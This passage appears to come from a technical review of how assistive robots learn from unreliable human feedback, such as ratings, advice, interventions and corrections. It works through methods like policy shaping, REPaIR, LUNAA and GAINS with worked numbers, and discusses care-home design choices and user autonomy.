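Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as evidence about which action is right, rather than as reward for the robot to collect. Suppose each signal is correct with probability C, the teacher's reliability, and the robot starts with no idea whether an action is right. After k approvals and m disapprovals, the probability of that record is Cᵏ(1 − C)ᵐ if the action is right and (1 − C)ᵏCᵐ if it is wrong. Comparing the two gives

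P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ),

where Δ = k − m is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals.

Suppose the drink arm's user has approved of an action three more times than she has disapproved of it. The probability that the action is right is 0.98 if C is 0.8, but 0.77 if C is 0.6. An arm that assumes C is 0.8 when it is really 0.6 will therefore estimate its chance of being wrong at about 2% instead of 23%. At the lower reliability, the arm would need ten more approvals than disapprovals to reach a probability of 0.98.

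At C = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5 whatever the user presses, so feedback has no effect. Below 0.5, it treats approval as evidence that an action is wrong and disapproval as evidence that it is right. At C = 0.2, an action with three more approvals than disapprovals has only a 1.5% chance of being right. The robot can therefore learn as much from a user who is always wrong as from one who is always right, as long as it knows which kind of user it has.

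The robot also learns from a task reward, which can limit the effect of a user's mistaken approvals. For each action, it multiplies the probability from feedback by the probability from its own learning, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose its own learning gives tilting the cup a probability of 0.3 and waiting 0.7. The user's approvals make tilting 98% likely to be right, and waiting gets 0.5 because she has never rated it. The robot then tilts with probability (0.3 × 0.98)/(0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.46.

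Griffith and colleagues report that policy shaping is robust to infrequent and inconsistent feedback. But the formula doesn't use some of the evidence about reliability. It gives the same answer for three approvals and no disapprovals as for 13 approvals and ten disapprovals, although a teacher with a reliability of 0.8 would very rarely produce the second split. It also uses one reliability value, C, everywhere, so it can't represent a user who judges grips well but can't see spills.

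### Checking feedback against the result

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) lets trust in feedback vary with the state and action. It gives the example of a teacher who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits. Her feedback may be excellent in the middle of the table but wrong near the limits, where she keeps approving of a short route that the arm can't follow.

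Their algorithm, REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), requires a task reward that is known to be correct. It can be sparse, such as a large reward for success and small penalties elsewhere. During each attempt, the software records every state, action and feedback signal. At the end, it adds up the task reward. For each combination of state, action and signal, it keeps the highest total from any attempt that included it. Call this number R, and let R_min and R_max be the lowest and highest such numbers for any combination. Trust in an approval is

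t = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min),

and trust in a disapproval is 1 − t. If trust is above an upper threshold, the software keeps the signal. If it is below a lower threshold, the software reverses the signal, and in between it discards it.

Suppose a sensor in the cup supplies the drink arm's task reward, the recorded totals range from −10 to 90, and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35. A carer approves of a quick turn that always jams the arm, and the best attempt containing it scored −6. Trust in her approval is 4/100, or 0.04, which is below the lower threshold, so the software changes it to disapproval. She disapproves of another move whose best attempt scored 70. Trust in her disapproval is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is between the thresholds, so the software discards it.

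The algorithm uses the highest total because a good action may be followed by a bad one, and a single success shows that an action needn't ruin the attempt. The drawback is that a poor action also looks good if a lucky recovery follows it.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues first tested REPaIR on a simulated task in which a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A simulated teacher gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong feedback in the rest. The researchers added REPaIR to policy shaping with C fixed at 0.8 and compared this combination with ordinary policy shaping at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99.

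| States with correct feedback | Values of C that REPaIR beat | Values of C that beat REPaIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40% |
| 20% | 60% | 0% |
| 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 60% | 30% |

In the remaining cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. REPaIR was clearly useful when 40% of states had correct feedback, but its wins in the last rows are less impressive than they look. Five of the ten values of C were below 0.5 and so reversed the teacher's signals. Nobody would choose these values for a teacher who was usually right, and they probably account for most of those wins. When the researchers added REPaIR to two versions of TAMER that also use a task reward, it did worse with perfect feedback than at least half of the settings it was compared with.

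With REPaIR, a designer doesn't have to guess the teacher's reliability but does have to choose two thresholds. The researchers set these separately for each algorithm and task. For policy shaping, the upper threshold was 0.35 in simulation and 0.95 on a physical robot.

In the physical test, an arm learned to find and grasp a cup on a grid of 16 positions. An object detector acted as the teacher, giving positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup's detected position. In a quarter of the positions, the gripper completely blocked the camera's view, so the detector could give negative feedback on a correct move. The task reward came from the gripper, which couldn't close fully if it was holding the cup. Over five runs, REPaIR averaged 1,788, compared with 1,680 for policy shaping with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). The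 test shows that the method runs on a real arm, but a detector with a blocked view makes different mistakes from a tired or polite person.

### Inconsistency, hindsight and hesitation

In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022) studied action advice rather than reward. They looked for signs of bad teaching in the teacher's behaviour as well as in the results. Their algorithm, LUNAA, scores each piece of advice from 0 to 1 in three ways.

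The first score measures consistency. The software stores the last ten pieces of advice for each state. If a share q of them recommended the same action, that action scores (q − 0.5)/0.5, or 0 if this is negative. An action recommended eight times out of ten scores 0.6, and one recommended five times scores 0. The second score, for hindsight, is adapted from REPaIR, which compares the best total reward after following the advice with the best and worst totals seen so far. The third score, for behavioural cues, is based on how long the teacher took to answer and how much her face moved while she was deciding. The software treats quick answers and still faces as signs of certainty.

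Trust is the lowest of the three scores, so a single low score is enough to make it low. If advice scores 0.6 for consistency, 0.9 for hindsight and 0.8 for behaviour, its trust is 0.6 and the robot rejects it with a probability of at least 0.4. This probability rises later in training as the robot relies more on what it has learned for itself.

In a simulated grid world, the researchers gave correct advice everywhere except in one square. When the wrong advice there varied, the consistency and hindsight scores helped the robot learn faster than it did with no advice or with a method that simply relied less on advice over time. When the advice there was always wrong in the same way, the scores gave no advantage over the simpler method, and both methods were slower than learning without advice. The consistency score can't detect a mistake that is repeated every time, and the hindsight score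 works only after the robot has found something better.

Adding simulated behavioural cues solved this problem, but the researchers had programmed the teacher to look uncertain when she was wrong. Learning was still faster than without advice when half of her correct advice looked uncertain, but slower than without advice when half of her wrong advice looked certain.

Twenty-eight people aged 18 to 35 then advised a real robot on sorting objects into boxes. In the first experiments, the objects and boxes were blue or orange, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could sense. Most of the participants' wrong advice was therefore about which box to use, and their advice about picking up objects was usually right. The researchers replayed this advice to different learning algorithms. LUNAA with consistency and hindsight learned significantly faster than the method that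 gradually relied less on advice. Because the advice was replayed, the comparison doesn't show how people would have reacted when a robot rejected their advice.

Response times indicated when people were unsure, but not when they were wrong. When people didn't find out whether their choice of box had been correct, they were confident in the wrong theory and chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice, with medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds. In a later experiment, they knew that weight mattered but had to judge unfamiliar objects, and their median time rose to 2.56 seconds, compared with 1.27 for advice unrelated to sorting. Facial movement didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers had to leave out seven bearded participants because the software read their faces poorly.

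The timing rule might underestimate how certain an older user is, because Scherf and colleagues set their time limits from the whole group's responses. Suppose the software counts an answer within two seconds as certain and one after six seconds as completely uncertain. A user whose weak hand takes five seconds to reach the button would get a certainty score of only 0.25 every time, however sure she was. The software would have to compare her response times with her own usual speed, which may vary with her medication.

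### Stepping in too late

A person can also give feedback by taking control, as when a carer stops the arm before it knocks over a glass. Software that learns from this usually penalizes whatever the robot did just before the carer stepped in, so what it learns depends on when the carer does so.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how repeatable this timing is. Two operators watched each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would have intervened. For both, more than half of the interventions varied by more than a third of a second. For the second operator, 13% varied by more than 3.3 seconds. The videos were identical each time, so the variation must have come from the operators. The studies of older and disabled users lack repeated ratings of this kind, although two operators are too few to show how much people differ.

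GAINS learns from interventions without trying to identify the badly timed ones. The robot receives a reward of 10 for success and −1 for the step before somebody takes over. GAINS estimates a range of possible returns for each action, from bad to good, whereas most learners would estimate only the average. It discards the most optimistic estimates during training. When the robot has to act, GAINS draws several candidate actions and selects the one whose worse outcomes have the highest average return.

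Suppose a robot arm can take a fast route or a slow one. The fast route scores 10 half the time and −1 the other half, when the carer steps in. The slow route always scores 4. The fast route has the higher average (4.5), but if the software averages only the worst 70% of outcomes, the fast route scores (5 × −1 + 2 × 10)/7, or about 2.1, and the arm takes the slow route.

On a simulated box-arranging task, GAINS reached a 94% success rate, 44 percentage points above RLIF, an earlier method that also learns from interventions. Removing its cautious choice of actions lowered success by 13.4% and added an average of 28 safety violations during training. On two easier tasks, another method did about as well as GAINS and learned faster. Two real robots using GAINS, one picking up a spoon and the other inserting a USB plug, reached success rates above 90% within an hour. In the simulations, people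 decided when to intervene but trained software made the corrections, so those results don't reflect the effect of people's clumsiness at the controls.

The same caution could be a problem in care. If a nervous carer often stops the spoon when it moves quickly, GAINS would treat these stops as signs of risk, and the robot may give up quick movements even though the user likes them.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes LfDI, a method in which the teacher rates on a four-level scale how late she intervened. Level 1 means that she stepped in after a minor mistake, and level 4 means that she was too late to prevent failure. The software compares stretches of behaviour. A stretch that led to an intervention at level 3 was probably worse than one that passed without intervention under supervision at level 3 or stricter. A lax supervisor's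 failure to intervene is much weaker evidence, so the software doesn't treat it as a sign that a stretch interrupted by a strict supervisor was acceptable. From many comparisons, the software learns a cost for each action, which helps it identify the early mistake as well as the emergency at the end.

The researchers had people supervise a simulated car on a motorway. Cars trained with LfDI crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for a method that only imitated people's corrections. LfDI's rate rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the delays people reported with the rough levels they had asked people to aim for. People intervened more than 2,200 times, far more than a carer reasonably could. LfDI also depends on the supervisor remembering how late she intervened, which might be hard for a user with memory loss.

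### Choices that look like slips

When people compare two attempts, software can look for choices that contradict the rest. LfDI and many other systems use a model in which each attempt has a score, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(A − B)).

Suppose earlier comparisons give the user's usual slow delivery a score of 4 and a fast one a score of 1. The model predicts with probability 0.95 that she prefers the slow one, but she picks the fast one. If she presses the wrong button 20% of the time, the probability that she preferred the slow delivery and pressed the wrong button is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the probability that she preferred the fast one and pressed the right button is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Her choice is therefore about 83% likely to be a mistake. A filter could discard it, reverse it or give it less weight.

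*Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, describes a neural network that learns from approval and disapproval. The network estimates whether the feedback is right, which can't be observed directly, and can generalise from one state to similar ones. In simulation, it matched or beat other methods on average.

Such filters work best when most of the earlier labels were correct. If the user began by giving polite answers instead of honest ones, her first honest complaint will look like a mistake. A complaint will also look like a mistake if she was honest all along but now wants her drink faster.

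### Detecting a lasting change

The software has to discard old feedback to follow a user whose wishes change, and LUNAA does this slowly. Suppose a user has advised the arm to go left ten times and then decides she wants it to go right. LUNAA calculates consistency from the last ten pieces of advice, so "right" scores 0 until she has given it six times. It then scores 0.2, so the arm rejects the sixth request with a probability of at least 0.8.

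A change detector compares recent feedback with older feedback and raises an alarm when they differ too much. Suppose the drink arm's user has approved of 90% of similar deliveries. The software checks each new batch of ten and raises an alarm if she approves of too few. The table shows how the cutoff for "too few" affects both false alarms and the time the software takes to detect a drop in her approval rate to 50%. It assumes that feedback signals are independent and that the drop happens just after a check.

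| Alarm if approvals out of ten are at most | Chance of a false alarm per check | Average deliveries before it detects the change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.0% | 11 |
| 6 | 1.3% | 12 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 16 |

With five deliveries a day, a limit of seven would cause a false alarm about once a month, and a limit of five about once every three years. The lower limit takes only five more deliveries on average to detect the change, so it seems worthwhile here. Smaller changes are harder to detect. If approval fell only from 90% to 80%, a limit of six would take about 83 deliveries to detect it, or more than two weeks. The right balance also depends on how much harm each error does. Sixteen cups with the handle on the wrong side are a nuisance, but 16 deliveries is far too long to wait if the user now chokes on large sips.

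The comparison has to be between similar situations. If a user's medication wears off before lunch, comparing lunch with breakfast could trigger an alarm every day. An alarm can show that the pattern of feedback has changed, but not why. A strict carer may have replaced a lenient one, or approval may have fallen because the robot has improved and the teacher now expects more, as COACH assumes.

None of the algorithms described above came with a test on people whose wishes changed over weeks.

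### What simulated teachers reveal

Researchers often use simulated teachers instead of people so they can set the error rate exactly. But two teachers with the same error rate can have very different effects on what the robot learns.

If a simulated teacher presses the wrong button at random 20% of the time, a majority vote over nine of her signals about an action is wrong only 2% of the time. A second teacher is always right in 80% of states and always wrong in the other 20%. Her average reliability is also 0.8, but in the bad states all nine signals are wrong. Policy shaping with C = 0.8 would then put the odds at 4⁹ to 1, or 262,144 to 1, in favour of the mistake, and more signals would raise those odds further.

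The difference grows over a long task. Suppose bringing a drink takes ten separate decisions. By taking majority votes of the first teacher's feedback, the robot gets all ten right about 82% of the time. With the second teacher, if the bad states are scattered at random, the robot avoids them in all ten decisions only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

In Scherf and colleagues' grid of 20 squares, wrong advice in a single square made learning fail when the robot kept relying on the advice. The simulated teacher in the REPaIR tests also gave wrong feedback in particular states. With REPaIR, policy shaping beat learning from the task reward alone only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, and one of the TAMER versions needed 80%.

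Real people's errors also depend on the situation. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students to teach the mountain-car task. Ten rated the car's last action, and ten told it which way to accelerate next. The students who gave ratings were about half as accurate as those who gave advice. Timing probably explains much of this. Advice to accelerate right is usually still good if it arrives one step late, but a late rating gets applied to a different action. The accuracy of ratings also varied widely from state to state, so a simulated teacher with one fixed error rate would have imitated these students poorly. The researchers suggest using their data to build more realistic simulated teachers.

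How often a teacher gives feedback also matters, and more isn't always better. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) simulated five robot arms that learned to reach a target. A simulated teacher checked a set share of movements. If a movement took the hand further from the target, the robot undid it and tried another. The researchers then tested each arm without the teacher. For two of the five arms, the table shows the difference in failure rate between learning with the teacher and learning without one.

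| Simulated arm | Movements checked | Difference early in training | Difference at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four joints (NAO) | 30% | −36 points | no significant difference |
| Four joints (NAO) | 99% | −40 points | +3 points |
| Seven joints (KUKA) | 30% | −17 points | −6 points |
| Seven joints (KUKA) | 99% | +61 points | −2 points |

"Early" means the point when the fastest-learning version of that arm had cut its failure rate to 25%. Frequent checking helped the smaller arm at first but badly delayed the larger one. Harnack and colleagues suggest that a teacher who removes nearly every mistake can make training too easy, because the arm seldom gets into awkward positions and so doesn't learn to get out of them on its own. They found no single best frequency, and on one arm they got better results by starting with no feedback and increasing it later.

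Their teacher could also be wrong, because moving away from the target is sometimes necessary to get round an obstacle. For this reason, they never checked every movement. If the drink arm's user disapproved whenever the cup moved away from her, an arm that always undid such movements could never get round a vase. Her feedback would be systematically wrong, even though each signal was accurate about the distance.

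### Why feedback alone isn't enough

Two hypothetical users of the same drink arm want opposite things. Anita wants the cup's handle towards her and presses the correct button 80% of the time. Beth wants the handle away from her, but she has misunderstood the buttons and presses the correct one only 20% of the time. Both therefore approve of "handle towards" 80% of the time and "handle away" 20% of the time, so the arm cannot distinguish them however much feedback it receives. It has to assume that people are usually right, so it turns the handle towards both users, even though Beth wants it turned away.

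Repeating a question helps only partly. If errors are random and a user's wishes stay the same, two signals about the same action agree with probability

C² + (1 − C)².

This is 0.68 for both Anita (0.8² + 0.2²) and Beth. The arm could therefore work out how noisy each user is, but not whether she is mostly right or mostly wrong.

The order of the signals gives the arm more information. Ten approvals followed by ten disapprovals look more like a lasting change than like random slips. But the user may have changed her mind, or a visitor may have put her remote control back upside down, so that she now presses the wrong button. The record is the same in both cases, and software that adapted to the change would be right only if she had changed her mind.

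A designer can make further assumptions, such as that people's wishes are simple or that most users want similar things. These assumptions will often be right, but they disadvantage people with unusual wishes. If nearly everyone prefers hot tea, software that has learned from other users may treat a woman's repeated requests for cold tea as errors. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues accept that the problem cannot be solved without further information, citing work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Most of the methods described here therefore assume that the robot can check feedback against some other source of information.

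| Method | What it needs besides feedback | What a home might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping | A value for C | A test in which the user also answers aloud |
| REPaIR | A correct task reward | A grip sensor, or a cup that measures how much she drinks |
| LUNAA | A task reward, and usual response times for the cues | The same sensors, and the user's own normal speed |
| GAINS | A signal for success | A camera, or a carer who confirms the result |
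| LfDI | Someone who can take over safely and say how late she was | A carer, at some meals |
| Filtering comparisons | Earlier choices that were mostly right | Repeated comparisons |
| Change detection | A period of reliable feedback | The first weeks of use, if somebody checks them |

Some of these references would be fairly easy to get in a home. In REPaIR's physical test, the arm's own gripper was enough to detect whether it had the cup. Sensors might also detect a spill or measure how much someone had drunk. It is much harder to measure whether the spoon came too fast or the user felt rushed, which only the user can judge.

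If the task reward used to check feedback leaves out the user's comfort, the software can reverse a valid complaint. Suppose the arm passes quickly in front of the user's face and she disapproves each time, but the cup always arrives and the attempt scores 98 out of 100 because the task reward counts only delivery. REPaIR would give her disapproval a trust of 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. With a lower threshold of 0.05, it would turn her disapproval into approval, as it is designed to do with feedback below that threshold.

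The reference may also come from a person, in which case the robot depends on that person's judgment. For their real robots, Zhang and colleagues trained the software that recognises success partly on 20 demonstrations for each task. If a carer provided the demonstrations of a successful meal, the robot would check the user's feedback against the carer's idea of success. That may be right when the carer is protecting the user from choking, but not when the carer wants the meal to finish sooner.

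To check a complaint about comfort, somebody would have to ask the user again. If she repeats the complaint aloud, there is no good reason for the software to treat it as mistaken.

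## Design choices that limit the damage

Asking the user again works only if the designer has planned for it. Designers can also limit the harm from bad feedback without identifying which feedback is bad, for example by using a learning method that gains nothing from extra praise, or by fixing some of the robot's behaviour so that learning can't change it. Most tests of these choices used young, healthy adults, so the case for using them in care rests partly on inference.

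### How the software reads a signal

A robot arm that treats approval as information about which action is right, rather than as a reward to accumulate, gains nothing from repeating a loop of praised movements. Experiments by Ho and colleagues favoured this kind of learner. However, its software takes into account only the possible user wishes that its designer listed.

Suppose the drink arm's list contains only "handle towards her" and "handle away from her", but the user wants a cup without a handle. She disapproves of all five deliveries, three with the handle towards her and two with it away. If the arm assumes that she presses the correct button nine times in ten, it calculates a probability of 0.9 that she wants the handle away from her. If the designer adds "neither" to the list, the same five signals give that option a probability of about 0.99, and the arm can ask her what she wants.

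Under myopic learning, a robot chooses each action using only the immediate feedback it predicts, so it gains no extra reward by planning to repeat a loop of approved actions. This method suits a user who judges each step, but she then has to teach the robot every detour. A designer could reduce this work by giving ordinary planning software a fixed goal, such as bringing a cup to the user's lips, and letting her approval determine only the cup's angle and speed. Neither method helps when she sincerely approves of something that does her no good.

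### Adding a second source

A robot coach that learns only from ratings can't discover that a popular exercise is useless. Kaushik and colleagues used measurements of exercise form instead of approval, and CARESSER's robot combined patients' scores with a therapist's demonstrations. Neither trial compared its method with learning from approval alone, so they show that using information other than approval is practical, but not how much harm it prevents.

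When the sources disagree, the software needs a rule for settling the conflict. Suppose the coach can choose an easy set of exercises (approval 0.9, benefit 0.2), a medium set (approval 0.8, benefit 0.6) or a hard set (approval 0.6, benefit 0.8). The designer could have it use a weighted average of approval and benefit, with a weight of 0.3 on benefit, or rule out any set with a benefit below 0.5 and let the coach choose the remaining set with the highest approval.

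| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Medium |
| Weighted average, after the user raises her rating of the easy set to 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | Easy |
| Minimum benefit, with the same raised rating | ruled out | 0.8 | 0.6 | Medium |

With an average, enough extra approval brings back the easy set, whether the user approves because she is tired or because the coach has flattered her. A minimum rules out the easy set but still lets her choose between the other two. However, whoever sets the minimum has a lot of power over her options, and it depends on an accurate measure. If a faulty sensor scores the medium set at 0.4, she can't choose it, however much she likes it.

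The software should also record who gave each rating. The designer could then count a carer's ratings when assessing delivery, but only the user's when assessing comfort, which the carer can't feel.

### Whose judgement should rule

Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Robots Collaborating with Humans*, write that a user who might have a disability and need help "cannot be seen as an expert". They mean that she may not act in ways the robot can easily interpret, and they designed their software to capture her preferences. But a designer could easily move from this claim to the much stronger one that she is a poor judge of her own needs.

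Defenders of the user's autonomy can point out that the robot acts on her body, often in her home, and that she lives with the result. Only she knows whether the feeding feels rushed or the help feels humiliating. A nondisabled person can skip exercises or eat badly without a machine overruling her, and needing a robotic arm to lift a cup is no reason to lose that freedom. The people who would overrule the user may misjudge her wishes, and they have interests of their own, such as finishing a meal quickly. If she depends on the robot to drink, she can't just stop using it when it ignores her.

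The argument for clinical benefit is that her button presses may not express what she wants overall. She may have started treatment because she wants to walk again, and a coach that eases off whenever she is tired defeats that plan. Exercise can hurt immediately but takes weeks to build strength, so her ratings will tend to favour the easy set even if she would choose the hard one on reflection. The robot may also have influenced her approval by telling her she has done enough. Some mistakes, such as giving thin liquids to someone who can't swallow them safely, may leave that person no chance to learn from the result.

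Designers can reduce the conflict between a user's wishes and her therapy goals by separating whether the robot obeys a signal from what it learns from it. A robot exercise coach can stop as soon as its user refuses an exercise without concluding that she never wants to do it again. She could decide whether to accept help and how it should feel, while a therapist sets the exercise plan with her agreement and reviews it if she keeps refusing. This seems a better default than letting either person's ratings control everything the robot does.

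Design choices don't settle the hardest cases. A man with advanced dementia may refuse every drink and be unable to explain why. The robot should not force him to drink, but it also shouldn't learn to stop offering. Somebody who knows him has to find out whether he is in pain, dislikes the cup or doesn't want to be kept alive.

### Switches, timing and undo

Many wrong signals come from the controls, and better controls may cost less than better algorithms. There is little direct evidence on which switches, time limits or rating scales help disabled people teach robots, so designers have to reason from related studies and simple calculations.

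Suppose a user with a tremor presses the wrong button 20% of the time, and the software counts a rating only when she presses the same button twice. If her errors are independent, both presses are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so 94% of the counted ratings are correct (0.64/0.68). But she has to press twice for each rating, and the software discards about a third of them. Bigger buttons or a head-operated switch might make her ratings as reliable without the extra presses.

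The arm can pause after each movement so that a late press still refers to the right movement. A three-second pause after each of ten movements adds half a minute to every drink. The software could instead measure her usual delay and adjust its timing to match, but it would have to measure it again if her speed changes with her medication.

A rating scale with two or three levels needs fewer buttons than one with ten, and people in the experiments described earlier seldom used a full scale anyway. However, the robot gets less detailed feedback.

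An undo command removes the effect of a mistaken signal, while pressing the opposite button only partly reverses it. Suppose a robot arm predicts a reward of 0.5 for a movement and updates its predictions with a step size of 0.1. If the user accidentally presses −1, the prediction falls to 0.35, and pressing +1 then raises it only to 0.415. To restore 0.5, the software has to record each signal and recalculate without the mistaken one.

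*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) builds this kind of undo into a system that learns from instructions and demonstrations. A language model turns a person's instructions, such as "slow down before turns", into the structure of a policy, and the demonstrations set its numerical weights. The person can remove an instruction or a demonstration, and the software then rebuilds or retrains the policy from what remains. It also shows a plain-English summary of the policy, so the person can spot a misunderstanding before the robot acts on it.

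In a test of the system, 34 people taught a simulated car to race. Those who could give instructions produced more robust driving than those who could give only demonstrations, and they did not find the system less usable. The test compared the whole system with a simpler one, so it doesn't isolate the value of undo or of the summary.

The analysis also left out one participant, whose car performed slightly worse than a car that only steered left. Excluding an outlier is common, but a designer of assistive robots would particularly want to know why teaching failed for that person. None of the 34 participants was older than 44.

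### Ratings alongside corrections and other feedback

Someone with only rating buttons can reject a movement but can't explain how to improve it. Beierling and Vollmer (2024), in *The Power of Combined Modalities in Interactive Robot Learning*, tested the effect of offering more kinds of feedback. Thirty-three people taught a Kinova robot arm to play minigolf by comparing 40 pairs of shots. Fifteen could only mark which shots they preferred. The other 18 could also mark a shot as one to build on or avoid, demonstrate a shot by hand, change the speed, change how much the arm experimented, and save a shot to return to later.

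The group with more options hit the hole significantly more often (p = 0.0007). They got their first hit after an average of 17.6 attempts, compared with 34.6 for the other group, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Their average satisfaction was 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.31 for the other group.

It is unclear which options helped. Using the speed control had a weak positive correlation with success, while marking shots to build on or avoid had almost none. The speed control acted directly on the arm instead of teaching it anything, and a ball that is too slow never reaches the hole. Only a quarter of people demonstrated a shot. For an assistive robot, the lesson may be to include a speed control, so that a user who wants the spoon to slow down doesn't have to teach the robot through ratings.

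Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, tested ratings alongside corrections. Twelve people aged 24 to 32 used a gamepad to teach a simulated arm, which had already learned from ten demonstrations. Their algorithm, CEILing, gives each step a weight q and trains the policy to minimise

L = −q log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability density that the policy gives to action a in state s. A good step has a weight of 1, so the arm becomes more likely to repeat it. A bad step has a weight of 0 and is ignored. If the teacher steers the arm, the corrected step gets a higher weight, equal to the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones.

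| Simulated task | Success with ratings only | Success with corrections only | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a microwave | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| Pressing a button | 41% | 92% | 94% |
| Lifting a saucepan lid | 42% | 80% | 91% |
| Unplugging a charger | 32% | 81% | 90% |

Corrections accounted for most of the improvement. Adding ratings helped further, but on the first two tasks the gain was small compared with the variation between users. Less skilled teachers benefited more from ratings, which let them discard bad movements they couldn't correct. On a real robot, the combined method succeeded in 78% to 98% of attempts across four tasks. The researchers didn't test the ratings-only version on the robot because they considered it too unsafe.

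The ratings-only version copied approved actions and discarded the rest, whereas TAMER would also have learned to avoid what people disliked, so this result doesn't show that interactive shaping always works badly. The comparison also favours people who can use a gamepad. If 15% of steps are corrections, each one gets a weight of 85/15, or about 5.7, so an accidental push from a user with a tremor would count for much more than a mistaken approval.

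CEILing also shows the risk of treating silence as approval. Every step starts with the label "good" and keeps it until the teacher changes it. This saves work for someone who is watching closely, but the arm records 20 steps a second. If a user closes her eyes for five seconds, the software stores 100 steps labeled "good" that she didn't see.

A "no opinion" button would let a user say that she is awake but has no view, and the software could leave any unrated step out of its training data. Beierling and Vollmer let people choose "both" or "neither", but "both" gave the two shots a reward of 100 each and "neither" gave them −100 each, so a person who couldn't tell had no accurate answer. With a "no opinion" button, the robot may learn more slowly, especially if people press it to avoid seeming rude.

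### Questions about what the robot doesn't know

Feedback can be correct and still be ambiguous. If a user pulls the drink arm away from a laptop, she also moves it away from the edge of the table and changes its path. She may care about only one of these changes. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding which part of the feedback is uncertain and asking about it.

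Their robot learns from demonstrations of carrying a coffee cup. It assumes that the probability of a person choosing a path is

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Each φ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. The matching θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how consistently she attended to it while demonstrating. If β is 0, the term is 0 whatever θ is, so the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright.

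The software first measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations, then compares this with the variation expected from simulated people who did or did not attend to that feature. If, for example, distance from the laptop varies too much, the robot says it is uncertain about that feature and requests more demonstrations. It then gives the new demonstrations more weight on that feature and less on the others.

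Twelve people with a mean age of 28.5 taught a real robot arm, which asked for demonstrations in one of three ways. It gave no explanation, showed them its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers scored the learned reward by the quality of the paths it selected, from 0 for the worst available path to 1 for the best. Naming the feature raised the score by 0.021 on average, while the other conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016.

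The differences were statistically significant but small, and they depended on the weighting. Without the weighting, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The question may therefore help mainly by allowing the software to interpret the answer.

Participants did not find the questions less work, and only five of the 12 preferred them. The task was also easier for the robot than it would be in a home, because the robot always named the right feature and the researchers had told participants that all four features mattered, so nobody could answer that they didn't care about the laptop.

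Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest letting people change the scene instead of correcting the robot's arm. The robot repeats the same movement while a person moves virtual objects until the movement becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, its original position must have been the problem. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models identified which object mattered when they learned from corrections to the arm, but one did when it learned from changes to the scene. The researchers supplied all the examples themselves, so it is not yet known whether other people would find this method natural.

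A user of the drink arm would probably find it easier to answer a spoken question, such as "Was it too fast?", than to give another demonstration. Answering still takes attention, and a user with memory loss may agree with whatever the robot suggests, so the robot should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

### Limits on what learning can change

A robot that learns from scratch makes its worst mistakes early, in front of the user. To move those mistakes into a simulator, Mehri Shervedani and colleagues trained a neural network to respond as an older person would, using recordings of nursing students helping older adults find objects. The robot's software practised with this simulated user before anyone met the robot.

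The recordings contained few misunderstandings because the people could see and hear each other well, so the researchers added artificial ones. During the first stage of training, they changed a quarter of the robot's correct interpretations into wrong ones. The simulated user matched the recorded person's next action 78% of the time. The researchers describe the results of their later test with people as promising but preliminary. Practice like this could have spared some children in Kiwi's trial weeks of games that were too hard, but it prepares a robot only for the mistakes its designers thought to simulate.

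After the robot enters the home, the designer can restrict learning to preferences within fixed safety limits. For example, the drink arm might learn to use any speed between 3 and 10 centimetres a second near the user's face, but the user's approval could not raise the upper limit. This protection doesn't depend on detecting bad feedback. But limits on single movements don't prevent a loop of safe movements that never delivers the drink, so the designer also needs to limit how long an attempt can last. Fixed limits may also exclude settings that an unusual user needs, so somebody qualified must be able to change them.

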